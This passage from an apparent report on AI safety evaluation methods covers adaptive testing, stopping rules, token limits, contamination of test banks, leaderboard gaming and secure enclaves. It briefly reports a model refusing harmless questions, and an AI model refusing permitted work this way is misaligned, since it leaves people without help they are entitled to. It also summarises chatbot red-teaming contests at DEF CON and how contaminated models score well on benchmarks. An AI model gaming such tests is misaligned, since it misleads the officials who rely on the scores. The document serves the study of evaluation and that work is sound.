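where *a*, the item's discrimination, determines how steeply the probability rises as ability overtakes difficulty. If ability and difficulty are equal, *P* is one half. In Heron's break-in tasks, success means getting the file, so a higher *θ* means a more dangerous model.

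Staff learn most about *θ* from an item whose result they can't predict. Fisher information measures how much an item contributes, and its formula is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*). With *a* = 1.5, an item whose difficulty matches the model's ability gives 0.56. An item two units too easy or too hard gives only 0.10, because the model will pass the easy item or fail the hard one about 95 per cent of the time. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total information, so staff would need about 20 matched items or 109 mismatched ones to reduce it to 0.3.

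Higher discrimination doesn't make up for a poor match between an item's difficulty and the model's ability. Doubling *a* to 3 raises the information from a matched item to 2.25, but lowers it to 0.02 for an item two units away. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) likewise finds that information is highest for items whose difficulty is near the model's current estimated ability, and that discrimination matters little for items far from that estimate.

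In an adaptive test, as *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) explains, the software runs the item that is most informative at its current estimate of the model's ability, updates the estimate from the result, and repeats until the uncertainty falls below a threshold. A model that breaks into an easy server gets a harder one next. According to a review of earlier work by Toby Pilditch of UK AISI, *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) cut the number of items by up to 90 per cent this way.

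The raw pass rate on an adaptive test means very little. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) warns that it may not be close to the pass rate on the whole benchmark, because the method picks items that are informative rather than representative. If the bank has items at every difficulty level, a weak model and a strong one will both pass about half the items they are given. A platform that uses this method has to publish the estimated ability, or the full-bank pass rate predicted from it, and explain why neither is a simple count.

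The method also needs to know how difficult each test is, which is usually measured by running many earlier models on the bank. A test for a newly discovered danger has no such history. Even a long history can mislead, because models don't all improve in the same order. UK AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the task set, so staff can't assume that a new model will pass every test the last one passed.

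A bigger drawback for safety work is that the method avoids items whose results seem nearly certain. If staff score safe behaviour, a request that Heron has a 95 per cent chance of refusing adds little to the estimate of its ability, so the software will probably skip it. Yet an official would want to know about a 5 per cent chance of Heron helping someone make a weapon. The software also reuses the same few informative items for models of similar ability, so those items are probably the first to leak through repeated submissions.

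### Deciding when there is enough evidence

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) gives the example of a suite of 200 tasks with 1,000 items each, where testing every item five times takes a million calls to a single model.

An upper limit on a model's failure rate is easiest to calculate when testing finds no failures. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5 per cent for a rate of 1 per cent and 300 trials. Staff who see no failures in 300 trials can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. As a rule of thumb, the limit is three divided by the number of trials, so a limit of one in a thousand takes 3,000 trials without a failure, and one in a million takes three million.

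A model can therefore pass every trial and still do a lot of harm. A model that fails one time in a thousand would get through 300 trials without a failure about three times in four. If people then sent it a million such requests, it would give harmful help about a thousand times.

Staff also have to choose the stopping rule before they begin. If they check the results after every item and stop as soon as the failure rate drops below 2 per cent, some bad models will have a lucky early run that ends the test. A precision rule is less open to this problem because staff stop when the estimate is precise enough, whether the failure rate is high or low. However, a run of early successes can still mislead them by making a rate near zero look precise.

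UK AISI's optstop is free software that applies a precision rule and works with the Inspect harness. During a test, it repeatedly recalculates a credible interval, the range that probably contains the model's true score given the results so far. It does this for each item, to decide whether to repeat that item, and for each group of items, to decide whether to continue with the group. Sampling stops when the interval is narrower than a width the tester has set, or when it has nearly stopped shrinking, since further trials would then add cost but little precision.

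Rare successes matter a great deal in tests of dangerous abilities, so optstop requires a narrower interval when the estimated success rate is below 1 per cent. It multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. With a target of five percentage points, the actual interval must therefore be narrower than one point.

Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings. Three used right-or-wrong questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, and the other six used a writing benchmark with two kinds of score. Each setting had about 200 items with ten attempts at each, or around 2,000 trials. Pilditch ran every trial while the software recorded where it would have stopped, so the shortened and full results came from the same answers. Optstop would have cut between 57 and 97 per cent of the trials. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortened score differed from the full one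 by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most.

Those savings are large, and the lost accuracy hardly matters in a comparison of writing ability, but it might matter in a safety test. The interval had a target width of 0.05, or five percentage points, which is twice Heron's failure rate in the earlier example. In a separate simulation with right-or-wrong scores, intervals that should have contained the true value 94 per cent of the time did so only about 80 per cent of the time. Pilditch acknowledges this, saying that the software guarantees a narrow interval but not that the interval contains the true value.

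The main experiment didn't test the safeguard for rare successes either, because even the lowest score was about 5 per cent. Pilditch checked it separately. All nine settings had the same basic design, and none involved an agent or dangerous behaviour. A platform would need to repeat the experiment on its own kind of test before relying on the savings.

In the setting with the most extreme saving, optstop would have stopped after 54 of 2,000 trials. The test had 200 items, so at least 146 of them would never have run. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* correctly says that every task "stays eligible" under this method, but an eligible task can't reveal a failure unless somebody runs it. If one of the unrun items had held the only request that got past a model's safeguards, the average score would have been fine and the test would have missed the failure it was meant to find.

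Staff also cannot simply combine optstop with a hunt for failures. Its calculations assume that items come in random order and that the results within a group are interchangeable, and Pilditch warns that choosing items adaptively may make the stopping decisions invalid. Staff could sensibly run two separate tests, a random one with a stopping rule to estimate the rate, and a hunt that ends only when time runs out. For the random test, UK AISI suggests starting in "shadow mode", in which the whole test runs as planned and the software reports what it would have saved.

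### How long each attempt should run

Staff also have to decide when to stop a single attempt. An agent trying to break into a server may work for hours, using up tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Testers usually set a limit. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports what happened when the institute raised that limit.

About 8 per cent of the institute's narrow cybersecurity tasks were solved only with a limit of 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. No model it tested could finish "The Last Ones", a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. On software engineering tasks, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25 per cent.

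A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones an official would worry about most. In cybersecurity and software engineering, UK AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one.

The institute summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. The best models had a horizon of roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the lower limit also understated progress. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60 per cent steeper at the higher limit.

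A stopping rule can't correct for any of this. If every attempt ends at 2.5 million tokens, more attempts will give a more precise estimate of what Heron can do in 2.5 million tokens. That estimate doesn't cover an attacker with a bigger token budget, and its narrow interval may give officials false confidence about that case.

More attempts and longer attempts draw on the same budget. With 5 billion tokens, staff can run 2,000 attempts of 2.5 million tokens each, or 100 attempts of 50 million. If Heron never succeeds, the short attempts put an upper limit of about 0.15 per cent on its success rate, and the long ones a limit of about 3 per cent. The looser limit is usually more useful, because a serious attacker can pay for long attempts and tokens keep getting cheaper. This is also the best argument for optstop, because staff can use the tokens saved on settled questions to run longer attempts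 at the hard ones.

More tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, a set of healthcare tasks, every model stopped improving within its usual token limit. The institute thinks the gains are biggest when an agent can check its own work, for example by running its code. It is trying to predict the results of long attempts from short ones, and to find the smallest limit beyond which a model solves no harder tasks. Until those methods work, a platform should publish scores at several limits, as UK AISI recommends, so readers can see whether the score was still rising when the test ended.

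### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A single average can also hide how consistent a model is. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with four versions of the same problem. The researchers ran 18 models on every question six times.

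The five best models answered between 96 and 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would get a whole family right, meaning all 16 answers correct across four attempts at each of the four versions. By this much stricter measure, the same five models averaged 86 per cent. For example, a model that gets a question right five times out of six would ordinarily score 83 per cent on it, but the chance that four attempts drawn from those six are all correct is only one in three.

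Small differences between models grow under this measure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on whole families. Some of that gap came from Claude refusing harmless questions, which the researchers counted as failures.

The number a platform should report depends on the danger. A criminal who wants a recipe needs the safeguards to fail only once. If a model refuses 98 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 50 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting an answer. An average over single tries therefore makes the safeguards look much stronger than they are.

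But attempts on the exam are not independent. If they were, models that got 97 per cent of single tries right would get all 16 right only about 60 per cent of the time. Kelly and colleagues found that they did so 86 per cent of the time. Mistakes cluster on particular questions. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which accounted for 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three versions together produced 11 wrong answers in 324 attempts.

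This affects the rule about 300 clean trials. Suppose Heron always fails on 1 per cent of the prompts in a bank and never on the rest. Staff who run 300 different prompts have a 95 per cent chance of finding a failure, but if they get their 300 results by running 30 prompts ten times each, the chance is only 26 per cent. Repeats help catch a model that fails only sometimes on the same prompt. Across the 18 models, such mistakes caused about half of the shortfall on whole families. Finding the mistakes behind the other half would take different prompts. Among the 12 best models, most families with any mistake had mistakes in just one of the four versions, so a bank with a single version of each problem would have missed many of them.

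The exam's scores don't measure how often models err in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model on a small panel had got it wrong, and they acknowledge that this makes the exam a collection of blind spots. Weighting the scores can't produce an everyday rate, because the researchers didn't sample the questions from ordinary requests with known probabilities. However, 16 of the 18 models in the results came out after question collection had ended, so the questions weren't chosen for those models' mistakes.

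Kelly and colleagues also used item response theory to choose 28 of the 136 families for publication. Those 28 ranked the models in almost the same order as the full exam (rank correlation 0.97), but finding each model's mistakes would still have required running the other 108.

### Risks that are not in the bank

All of these methods choose among existing test items. Heron's weighted failure rate of 2.45 per cent is an estimate for a bank of 10,000 requests from would-be criminals. It doesn't cover an ordinary customer who asks Heron to tidy up a database and loses all the records, because the bank contains no such request. Running more tests from the bank or improving the weights would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't reveal that accident.

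Marks suggests that anyone who relies on an evaluation should ask "What didn't we test?" Staff can answer part of that by comparing the bank with their original list of feared harms. To find harms nobody listed, they need other sources, such as reports of what has gone wrong since release and human testers who follow their own hunches. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI. Gödel showed that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. NIST says the proof supports continually monitoring and updating AI systems.

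Updating the bank makes scores harder to compare over time. If staff add 500 items about accidental damage and Heron fails a third of them, its failure rate across the bank will rise from about 2.5 to nearly 4 per cent, although Heron hasn't changed. To tell whether a rise comes from a worse model or from better tests, staff have to keep the old items as a separate series and run earlier models on the new ones.

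## Keeping the tests out of training data

A test bank is useful only while the models under test have not learned from it. If Heron's developer trains it on the bank's disguised requests, on purpose or by accident, Heron may refuse those requests but still comply when they are reworded, so it will look safer than it is. Leaking a test of dangerous abilities, such as the break-in tasks, would make Heron look more dangerous than it is. Most experiments on contamination use mathematics or programming questions, which have definite answers. They show that leaks can change scores a lot, but not how far a leak would distort a safety test.

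### Copies of published items

The simplest leak happens when someone posts a test online and a developer's software collects the page along with the rest of the web. In an early attempt to measure the effect, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8k, a popular public set of school arithmetic problems. To check that the new set, called GSM1k, was no harder, they timed 14 people on both. In 15 minutes, these people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones. The worst models did 8 per cent worse on the new problems, but the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the leading models could reason well enough to solve such problems whether or not they had seen them before.

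Memorization helps a model more on harder tests. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight Chinese model, only the first 60 per cent of each problem in MATH-500, a public set of competition problems. The model reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6 per cent of the problems and correctly answered 53.6 per cent. A Meta model of similar size scored 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On a set of problems from May 2025, Qwen's completion rate fell to zero.

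The leading developers' models have memorised test items too. SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 500 programming problems that each require a model to fix a fault in real software. OpenAI had GPT-5 question OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the problems for up to 15 turns each, adjusting its approach along the way. All three models recalled details of at least some problems or their official fixes, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Gemini needed only a problem's ID to recite parts of the description and the fix, including line numbers. GPT-5 had been given the answers, so OpenAI checked that it hadn't revealed them to the other models. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on this benchmark.

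To measure how much a leak raises a score, researchers have to control how many copies of the test are in the training data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch on web text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of a 5,000-problem mathematics test. Up to 10 copies made little difference, but at around 100 copies the scores jumped close to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores fell back to almost zero, so the models had memorised the text without learning any mathematics. Training on more fresh data weakened the effect. A single stray web page may therefore do little harm, but larger models gained more from the same number of copies, and the largest in the experiment was tiny by current standards.

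Leaks do more damage during fine-tuning, a later stage of training that uses far less data. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 15,000 clean examples gave an average score of 42.5 per cent across six benchmarks. Replacing some of those examples with three copies of the benchmarks raised the average to 53.3 per cent. Fine-tuning on 1.2 million clean examples, 80 times as many, gave 61.2 per cent, so the leaked items raised the score more than half as much as the extra clean data did.

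### Paraphrases

Developers try to remove leaked items before training. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes one method, used for a family of open-source models. The models' developers searched their training data for runs of eight words that also appeared in a test item, scored each document on how much of the item it contained, and removed those with high scores. They found contamination in at most 0.026 per cent of the documents in any part of the data. They acknowledge that the method can't find paraphrased or translated items.

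Training on paraphrased test items can raise scores a great deal. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports that models trained this way matched GPT-4, then a leading model, on three popular benchmarks. Until recently it was unclear how many such paraphrases real training data contains. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for them in Olmo 3's published training data. They searched all of the fine-tuning data and 1 per cent of the rest for passages similar in meaning to a test item, then had an AI judge whether learning to solve the passage would be enough to solve the item. They found such a duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76 per cent of those in CodeForces, a harder set. The best standard filter caught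 only 6.5 per cent of the CodeForces duplicates and under 1 per cent of the MBPP ones.

They then tested how training on paraphrased test items affects scores. They split MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, into two halves of 125 items, wrote four paraphrases of each item in one half, and mixed these 500 paraphrases with 9,500 ordinary training examples. Three models trained on the mixture scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than the same models trained on ordinary examples alone, even though the mixture contained no version of those items. The models had learned something about the test as a whole. On a related test, the gains were small or absent.

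The researchers call this dose realistic because they found roughly four paraphrases per 10,000 examples for a typical MBPP problem. But they paraphrased 125 test items at once, so one training example in 20 was a paraphrase of a test item. For one of the three models, part of the gap arose because the clean version got worse during training. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but its direction was the same in all three models.

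Schaeffer and colleagues, by contrast, saw no gain on reworded problems. The most likely explanation is that their models were too small to do more than memorise text, while models at least 20 times larger, which could already reason a little, learned the general pattern of the test.

Keeping a bank secret doesn't prevent this kind of contamination, because the training data can include very similar problems even if nobody leaks an item. One MBPP problem is to write a program that flattens a nested list, and programmers have been publishing solutions for decades. If one of Heron's break-in tasks relies on a well-known flaw in popular server software, the solution is probably online already.

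Testing a model for signs of contamination has similar gaps. One method, which *Excess Separability* (2026) calls the most statistically careful of its kind, compares the probability the model assigns to the test items in their published order and in shuffled orders. A model that was not trained on the file should not assign a higher probability to the published order, so a clear difference in that order's favor is strong evidence of a leak. But the method misses paraphrased items and items that leaked one at a time.

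### People and servers that see the questions

The people who write and check a secret test item can still leak it. Researchers at Scale AI, a company that also sells training data to AI developers, built GSM1k, and each problem went through writers, reviewers, a second solver and a quality team. There is no sign that anyone misused the problems. But a contractor who writes both test items and training examples could easily reuse an idea without copying a sentence, and filters would miss the paraphrase. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of this kind of leak. A platform could forbid its contractors to work for developers, though it would lose some of the best experts, or it could show each contractor only a small part of the test bank.

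The hardest leak to close is through the testing itself, since every question to a closed model passes through its developer's servers. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that encrypting the questions in transit doesn't help, because the server has to decrypt them before the model can read them, so the developer receives the test in plain text. Zhang and colleagues had to send GSM1k to developers this way. They believed that developers don't usually train on such prompts, but held back some extra problems in case they were wrong.

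Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, shows how valuable such prompts can be. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A developer that serves its own model receives every prompt sent to that model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data. To measure the benefit to a developer, they fine-tuned a model on mixtures of Arena data and other examples, keeping the total amount fixed. With no Arena data, the model won 23.5 per cent of its contests on ArenaHard, a test made from similar prompts. With 70 per cent Arena data, it won 49.9 per cent, but improved little on other tasks. The experiment doesn't show whether any developer has trained on the prompts it received.

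### Learning the answers from the scores

Even if nobody ever sees the items, the scores can give the answers away. Suppose a platform has 1,000 yes-or-no items and tells participants only what percentage of each answer sheet is right. Someone who knows nothing about the subject can still reach about 60 per cent:

1. They submit 100 answer sheets filled in by tossing a coin. A sheet gets 500 answers right on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × ¼), or about 15.8. The typical sheet therefore misses 500 by about 12.6 answers, since the average distance from the mean is √(2/π), or 0.8, of a standard deviation.
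2. They flip every answer on each sheet that scored below half. A sheet with 487 right answers becomes one with 513. The 100 sheets are now right about 51.3 per cent of the time.
3. For each item, they take the majority answer. On average 51.3 of the 100 sheets are right about it, with a standard deviation of 5. That average is a quarter of a standard deviation above 50, so the majority is right with a probability of about 60 per cent.

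With *k* sheets and *n* items, the gain over guessing is roughly √(*k*/*n*)/π, as long as the gain is small. Quadrupling the number of sheets therefore nearly doubles the gain. With 400 sheets, the score would be about 69 per cent, but the same person would still get 50 per cent on new items.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe a slightly weaker version of this attack, which discards the sheets that score below half instead of flipping them and would reach about 57 per cent here. They prove that its gain also grows with √(*k*/*n*), even if the organiser rounds the scores to about the nearest three points. They tried it on a simulated competition with 12,000 answers, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. The public score climbed steadily, while the score on the other 8,000 stayed at about half.

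Under their defence, the Ladder, the organiser announces a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Of 100 random sheets, only about five should beat all the earlier ones, so the attacker learns something useful from about five instead of 100.

The proof that this works against any strategy counts the score histories a participant could see. A participant's next submission can depend only on the scores so far. If each announced improvement is at least *η* on a scale from 0 to 1, there can be only about 1/*η* improvements, so there are relatively few possible histories. For any one history, the submissions are fixed, and the ordinary formulas for sampling error apply. The chance of a misleading score is small for each history and stays small when added up over all of them. With a well-chosen *η*, the error is at most of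 the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^⅓. If *n* is 1,000, going from a thousand submissions to a million raises this limit by only about 15 per cent, whereas √(*k*/*n*) would grow more than thirtyfold.

For a bank of 1,000 items, however, the guarantee permits errors of tens of percentage points. Experiments give better evidence that the Ladder is practical. It withstood Blum and Hardt's own attack, and when they applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating competition, the ranking hardly changed. The Ladder is weaker against a participant with several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of items needed for the same accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

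A safety platform couldn't adopt the Ladder unchanged, because if a new version of Heron were more dangerous than the last, the Ladder would repeat the old score. Staff could give the developer the Ladder's score and give officials the real one. They would also have to be careful with transcripts, because the transcript of a successful attack reveals the whole item at once. Staff should remove from the bank any item the developer has seen this way.

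Reuse can spoil a test even if nobody cheats. *Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) observes that when developers repeatedly try to improve their scores on a popular benchmark, they keep the techniques that suit that benchmark.

Developers can also exploit chance by testing many versions and publishing only the best result. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let some companies do this, and that Meta had 27 unnamed versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. They also entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of roughly 20 points either way. If those are 95 per cent intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points above its true level by luck. Scores vary more when the versions really differ, and two variants of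 another model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but their figures are inconsistent. They report a gain of 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and 50 points from 20 in another. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the site. Still, the test with identical copies is simple enough for anyone to repeat. The researchers recommend that the site publish every score permanently and limit each developer to a stated number of versions at a time, such as three.

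### Ordinary defences

Sequestering test data stops developers from collecting published copies. AITE relies on this method, and NIST claims only that it "mitigates the risk" of contamination. The main drawback is the labour, because the platform has to write and check its own items. Zhang and colleagues started with 2,108 problems and ended up with 1,205. A less obvious drawback is that developers can't filter out items they haven't seen. K2-Horizon's developers could search for test items because they had copies, but if a secret item leaks, even an honest developer won't know what to remove.

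If the evaluator runs the model on its own computers, the developer cannot log the questions. A government can do this with open-weight models. With a closed model, the developer would have to hand over the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and anyone who stole them could run the model without safeguards. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights unencrypted in order to protect a benchmark.

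A no-retention agreement, in which the developer promises not to log the prompts or train on them, costs little and works with any model. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that such agreements have long kept outside testers' prompts confidential. All three work at Google, which makes such promises. Testers have no way to verify that a developer keeps its promise. Trask and colleagues, many of whom also work at Google, accept that even an honest company could leak prompts into training data by mistake.

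A marker string is a unique run of characters that the platform puts in every file containing test items so that developers can exclude those files from training. Adding it takes almost no effort and reveals no items. OpenAI recommends that developers filter for such strings strictly and that testers also put published items behind a password. The string doesn't help if someone copies a question without it, and it works only if developers choose to filter for it. A platform could include the string in each prompt so that developers could also filter out logged prompts, but the model could then detect that it was being tested.

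Replacing test items regularly limits the damage from every kind of leak, because a leaked item soon goes out of use. Software can generate some kinds of item without limit. Wu and colleagues wrote a program that builds arithmetic problems of any length from random numbers. Qwen's accuracy fell steadily as the problems got longer, as expected if the model was calculating instead of remembering. For Heron, a program could build each server with new file names, passwords and faults.

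Generated items have a narrower range than items people write, because they are variations on a template. As Zhang and colleagues note, changing the numbers in a problem produces only a tiny part of the questions a test could include. The MuSR experiment also suggests that a model trained on some items can improve on others of the same design. Staff therefore need new templates as well as new items, and each change makes scores harder to compare with earlier ones.

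### Testing inside an enclave

Isaac and colleagues describe the traditional choice as one between exposing the test and exposing the model. An enclave offers a way to avoid both. It is a protected area of a computer in which the chip encrypts everything in memory, so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. Trask and colleagues explain how a test works:

1. One side rents a computer with an enclave and starts the testing software on it.
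2. The chip computes a fingerprint of all the software it is running and signs it with a secret key based on numbers that the manufacturer built in. Both sides check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the software they expect.
3. The developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the test items, both encrypted. Either side can hide parts of its code from the other, but the enclave lets hidden code use only approved functions that can't send data out.
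4. The enclave runs the test, sends the overall scores to the evaluator and shuts down.

In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for this purpose, tried the idea with staff from UK AISI and the developer Anthropic. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small-scale test in which an open-source model stood in for Anthropic's own. The test used GPT-2, a model from 2019, and five items from a biology dataset, so neither side had a secret to protect.

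A trial with confidential material followed in August 2026. Google DeepMind put Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its smaller models, into an enclave. AVERI, a research institute, tested it on unpublished prompts from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about content harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. Trask and colleagues estimated the extra computing at less than 5 per cent, based on an earlier measurement.

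This is the most promising answer to the central difficulty, but it requires evaluators to trust others instead of the developer. Trask and colleagues say that the protection holds unless the company that owns the computers colludes with the chip's manufacturer, or someone finds a flaw in the software. In the trial, Google owned both the computers and the model, so the evaluators depended on the chip manufacturers and on their own checks of the software. A government could reduce this risk by renting computers from a company with no stake in the result.

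The method also suits a fixed list of prompts, which fits easily into an enclave, better than red-teaming. A red-teamer has to read each answer before choosing the next attack, and this design releases only overall scores. An agent like Heron would also need its target servers inside the enclave. Model size is another obstacle, because the trial used a single graphics processor and leading models run on many. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that trusted output from one chip might not give auditors enough information. An enclave also does nothing about paraphrases or repeated scores.

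The US government has begun to study the approach. In March 2026, CAISI, NIST's AI testing centre (renamed CAISSI that autumn), signed a research agreement with OpenMined. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes their plan to use OpenMined's software to study ways of testing AI when the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential. The results are meant to inform voluntary standards. The announcement names no model to be tested and gives no deadline, so it shows interest in the method but adds no evidence that it works.

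### Checking a test that nobody can see

The main objection to secret tests is that outsiders can't find the mistakes in them, and even careful testers make many. Three engineers reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release. OpenAI later audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. In one, the scoring program rejected any solution that didn't include a function called "get_annotation", a name missing from the problem description. The flaw rate across all 500 problems may be lower, since the audit covered only those the model often failed, but the flawed problems it found make up about 16 per cent of the set.

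Scoring software can be wrong too. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a popular harness scored the mathematics test's own reference answers at only about 70 per cent. They found the error because both the harness and the answers were public. If a secret safety test had a similar fault, a developer might delay a harmless model or release a dangerous one, and no one outside the platform could find out why.

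Publishing the software and keeping only the test items secret would expose errors like that one. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish their code and included 50 sample problems with their paper. Outsiders can use a sample to judge the quality of the remaining items if someone other than the platform draws it at random. But models can also be trained on the sample. In another of Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments, training on one half of MuSR raised a model's score on both halves from 66 per cent to about 87. A platform should therefore keep its samples small.

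Releasing test items after they are retired is safer. Zhang and colleagues committed in advance to publishing all of GSM1k by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open-source models scored 95 per cent on it. Without a fixed date, an operator who wanted to hide problems could keep calling the items "in use" indefinitely. The drawback of waiting is that outsiders find mistakes in the items only after officials have acted on the scores.

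*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a different kind of check, in which an enclave publishes a signed record linking the result to fingerprints of the model and the test. This proves that the platform ran the test it says it ran, but not that the test was any good. If the platform later released the test items, however, anyone could compute their fingerprint and confirm that they produced the original score.

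Canada's government advises evaluators to share enough for people to understand and trust their results, in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*. For most tests, a platform could do that by publishing its software, a small random sample of test items and, on a fixed date, the retired items. Items still in use are worth keeping secret despite the loss of transparency, because a developer could block exactly the disguised requests on a published list. Some items can never be published, such as those that describe how to make a nerve agent. Outside experts with security clearance could check these, but the public would have to trust the experts' judgment.

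## What public red-teaming exercises have found

Inviting a crowd to attack a system however they like can reveal harms that are missing from a test bank. Governments have backed several such events since 2023. The testers found many failures, including some that a team of English-speaking engineers would probably have missed. The number of failures found is hard to interpret because it depends on who came, what the organisers rewarded and how the judges defined a failure.

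### Two summers at DEF CON

*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that the White House and several technology companies sponsored a contest to break chatbots at DEF CON, an annual hackers' convention in Las Vegas, in August 2023. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists eight model suppliers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and three organisers: SeedAI, AI Village and Humane Intelligence. The contest drew 2,244 people.

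Each contestant had 50 minutes and a list of 21 tasks, and winners received a graphics card. One task in the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, was to get a chatbot to claim a qualification, such as a therapist's licence. SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 states, so not all the testers were professional hackers. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* describes one tester, Carlos Moreno, who wanted to see how students in his home state of Oklahoma could use chatbots to navigate its conflicts over the teaching of history.

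Contestants submitted 2,702 attempts for judging. The chatbots were easy to lead into error but rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules. According to ITPro Today, the judges accepted 76 per cent of the submissions on faulty mathematics, 61 per cent of those on false geography and 45 per cent of those on false legal information.

Contestants chose what to submit and sent about 61 messages for every submission, so someone could have tried a dozen sums before submitting one the chatbot got wrong. These figures therefore don't mean that the chatbots got three quarters of their sums wrong. The differences between tasks are also doubtful. Anyone with a calculator can check a sum, but few contestants would have known whether a legal claim was false, and their wrong guesses would have lowered the legal figure.

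*DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* (Crouse, 2023) reports that the organisers' data went to the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus. The public got a report by people from Humane Intelligence, Cohere and Google. Cohere and Google had supplied models for the contest, and all the partners, including the companies, received the report for review before publication. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* reproduces the report's claim that its analysis was independent.

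According to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), contestants at the 2024 event used Inspect, the British testing software, to document flaws in one model, and no longer hunted for single prompts that would draw embarrassing responses from several models. The model tested was OLMo, an open language model. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that 495 people prepared 200 flaw reports in two days and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

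The rules defined a flaw as any unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design", so contestants had to compare OLMo with its documentation. The organisers had deliberately included claims in the documentation that no model could meet. A report of this kind is more useful to a developer than a strange answer on its own, because it identifies which documented claim the model failed to meet. But the definition also favours developers who claim very little for their models. Because the organisers had changed the model, the task and the rules, nobody could use the two events to judge whether chatbots had become safer in the intervening year.

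### ARIA's three kinds of test

NIST designed its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme to study what happens when people use an AI application and when they attack it. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot in autumn 2024, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (2025).

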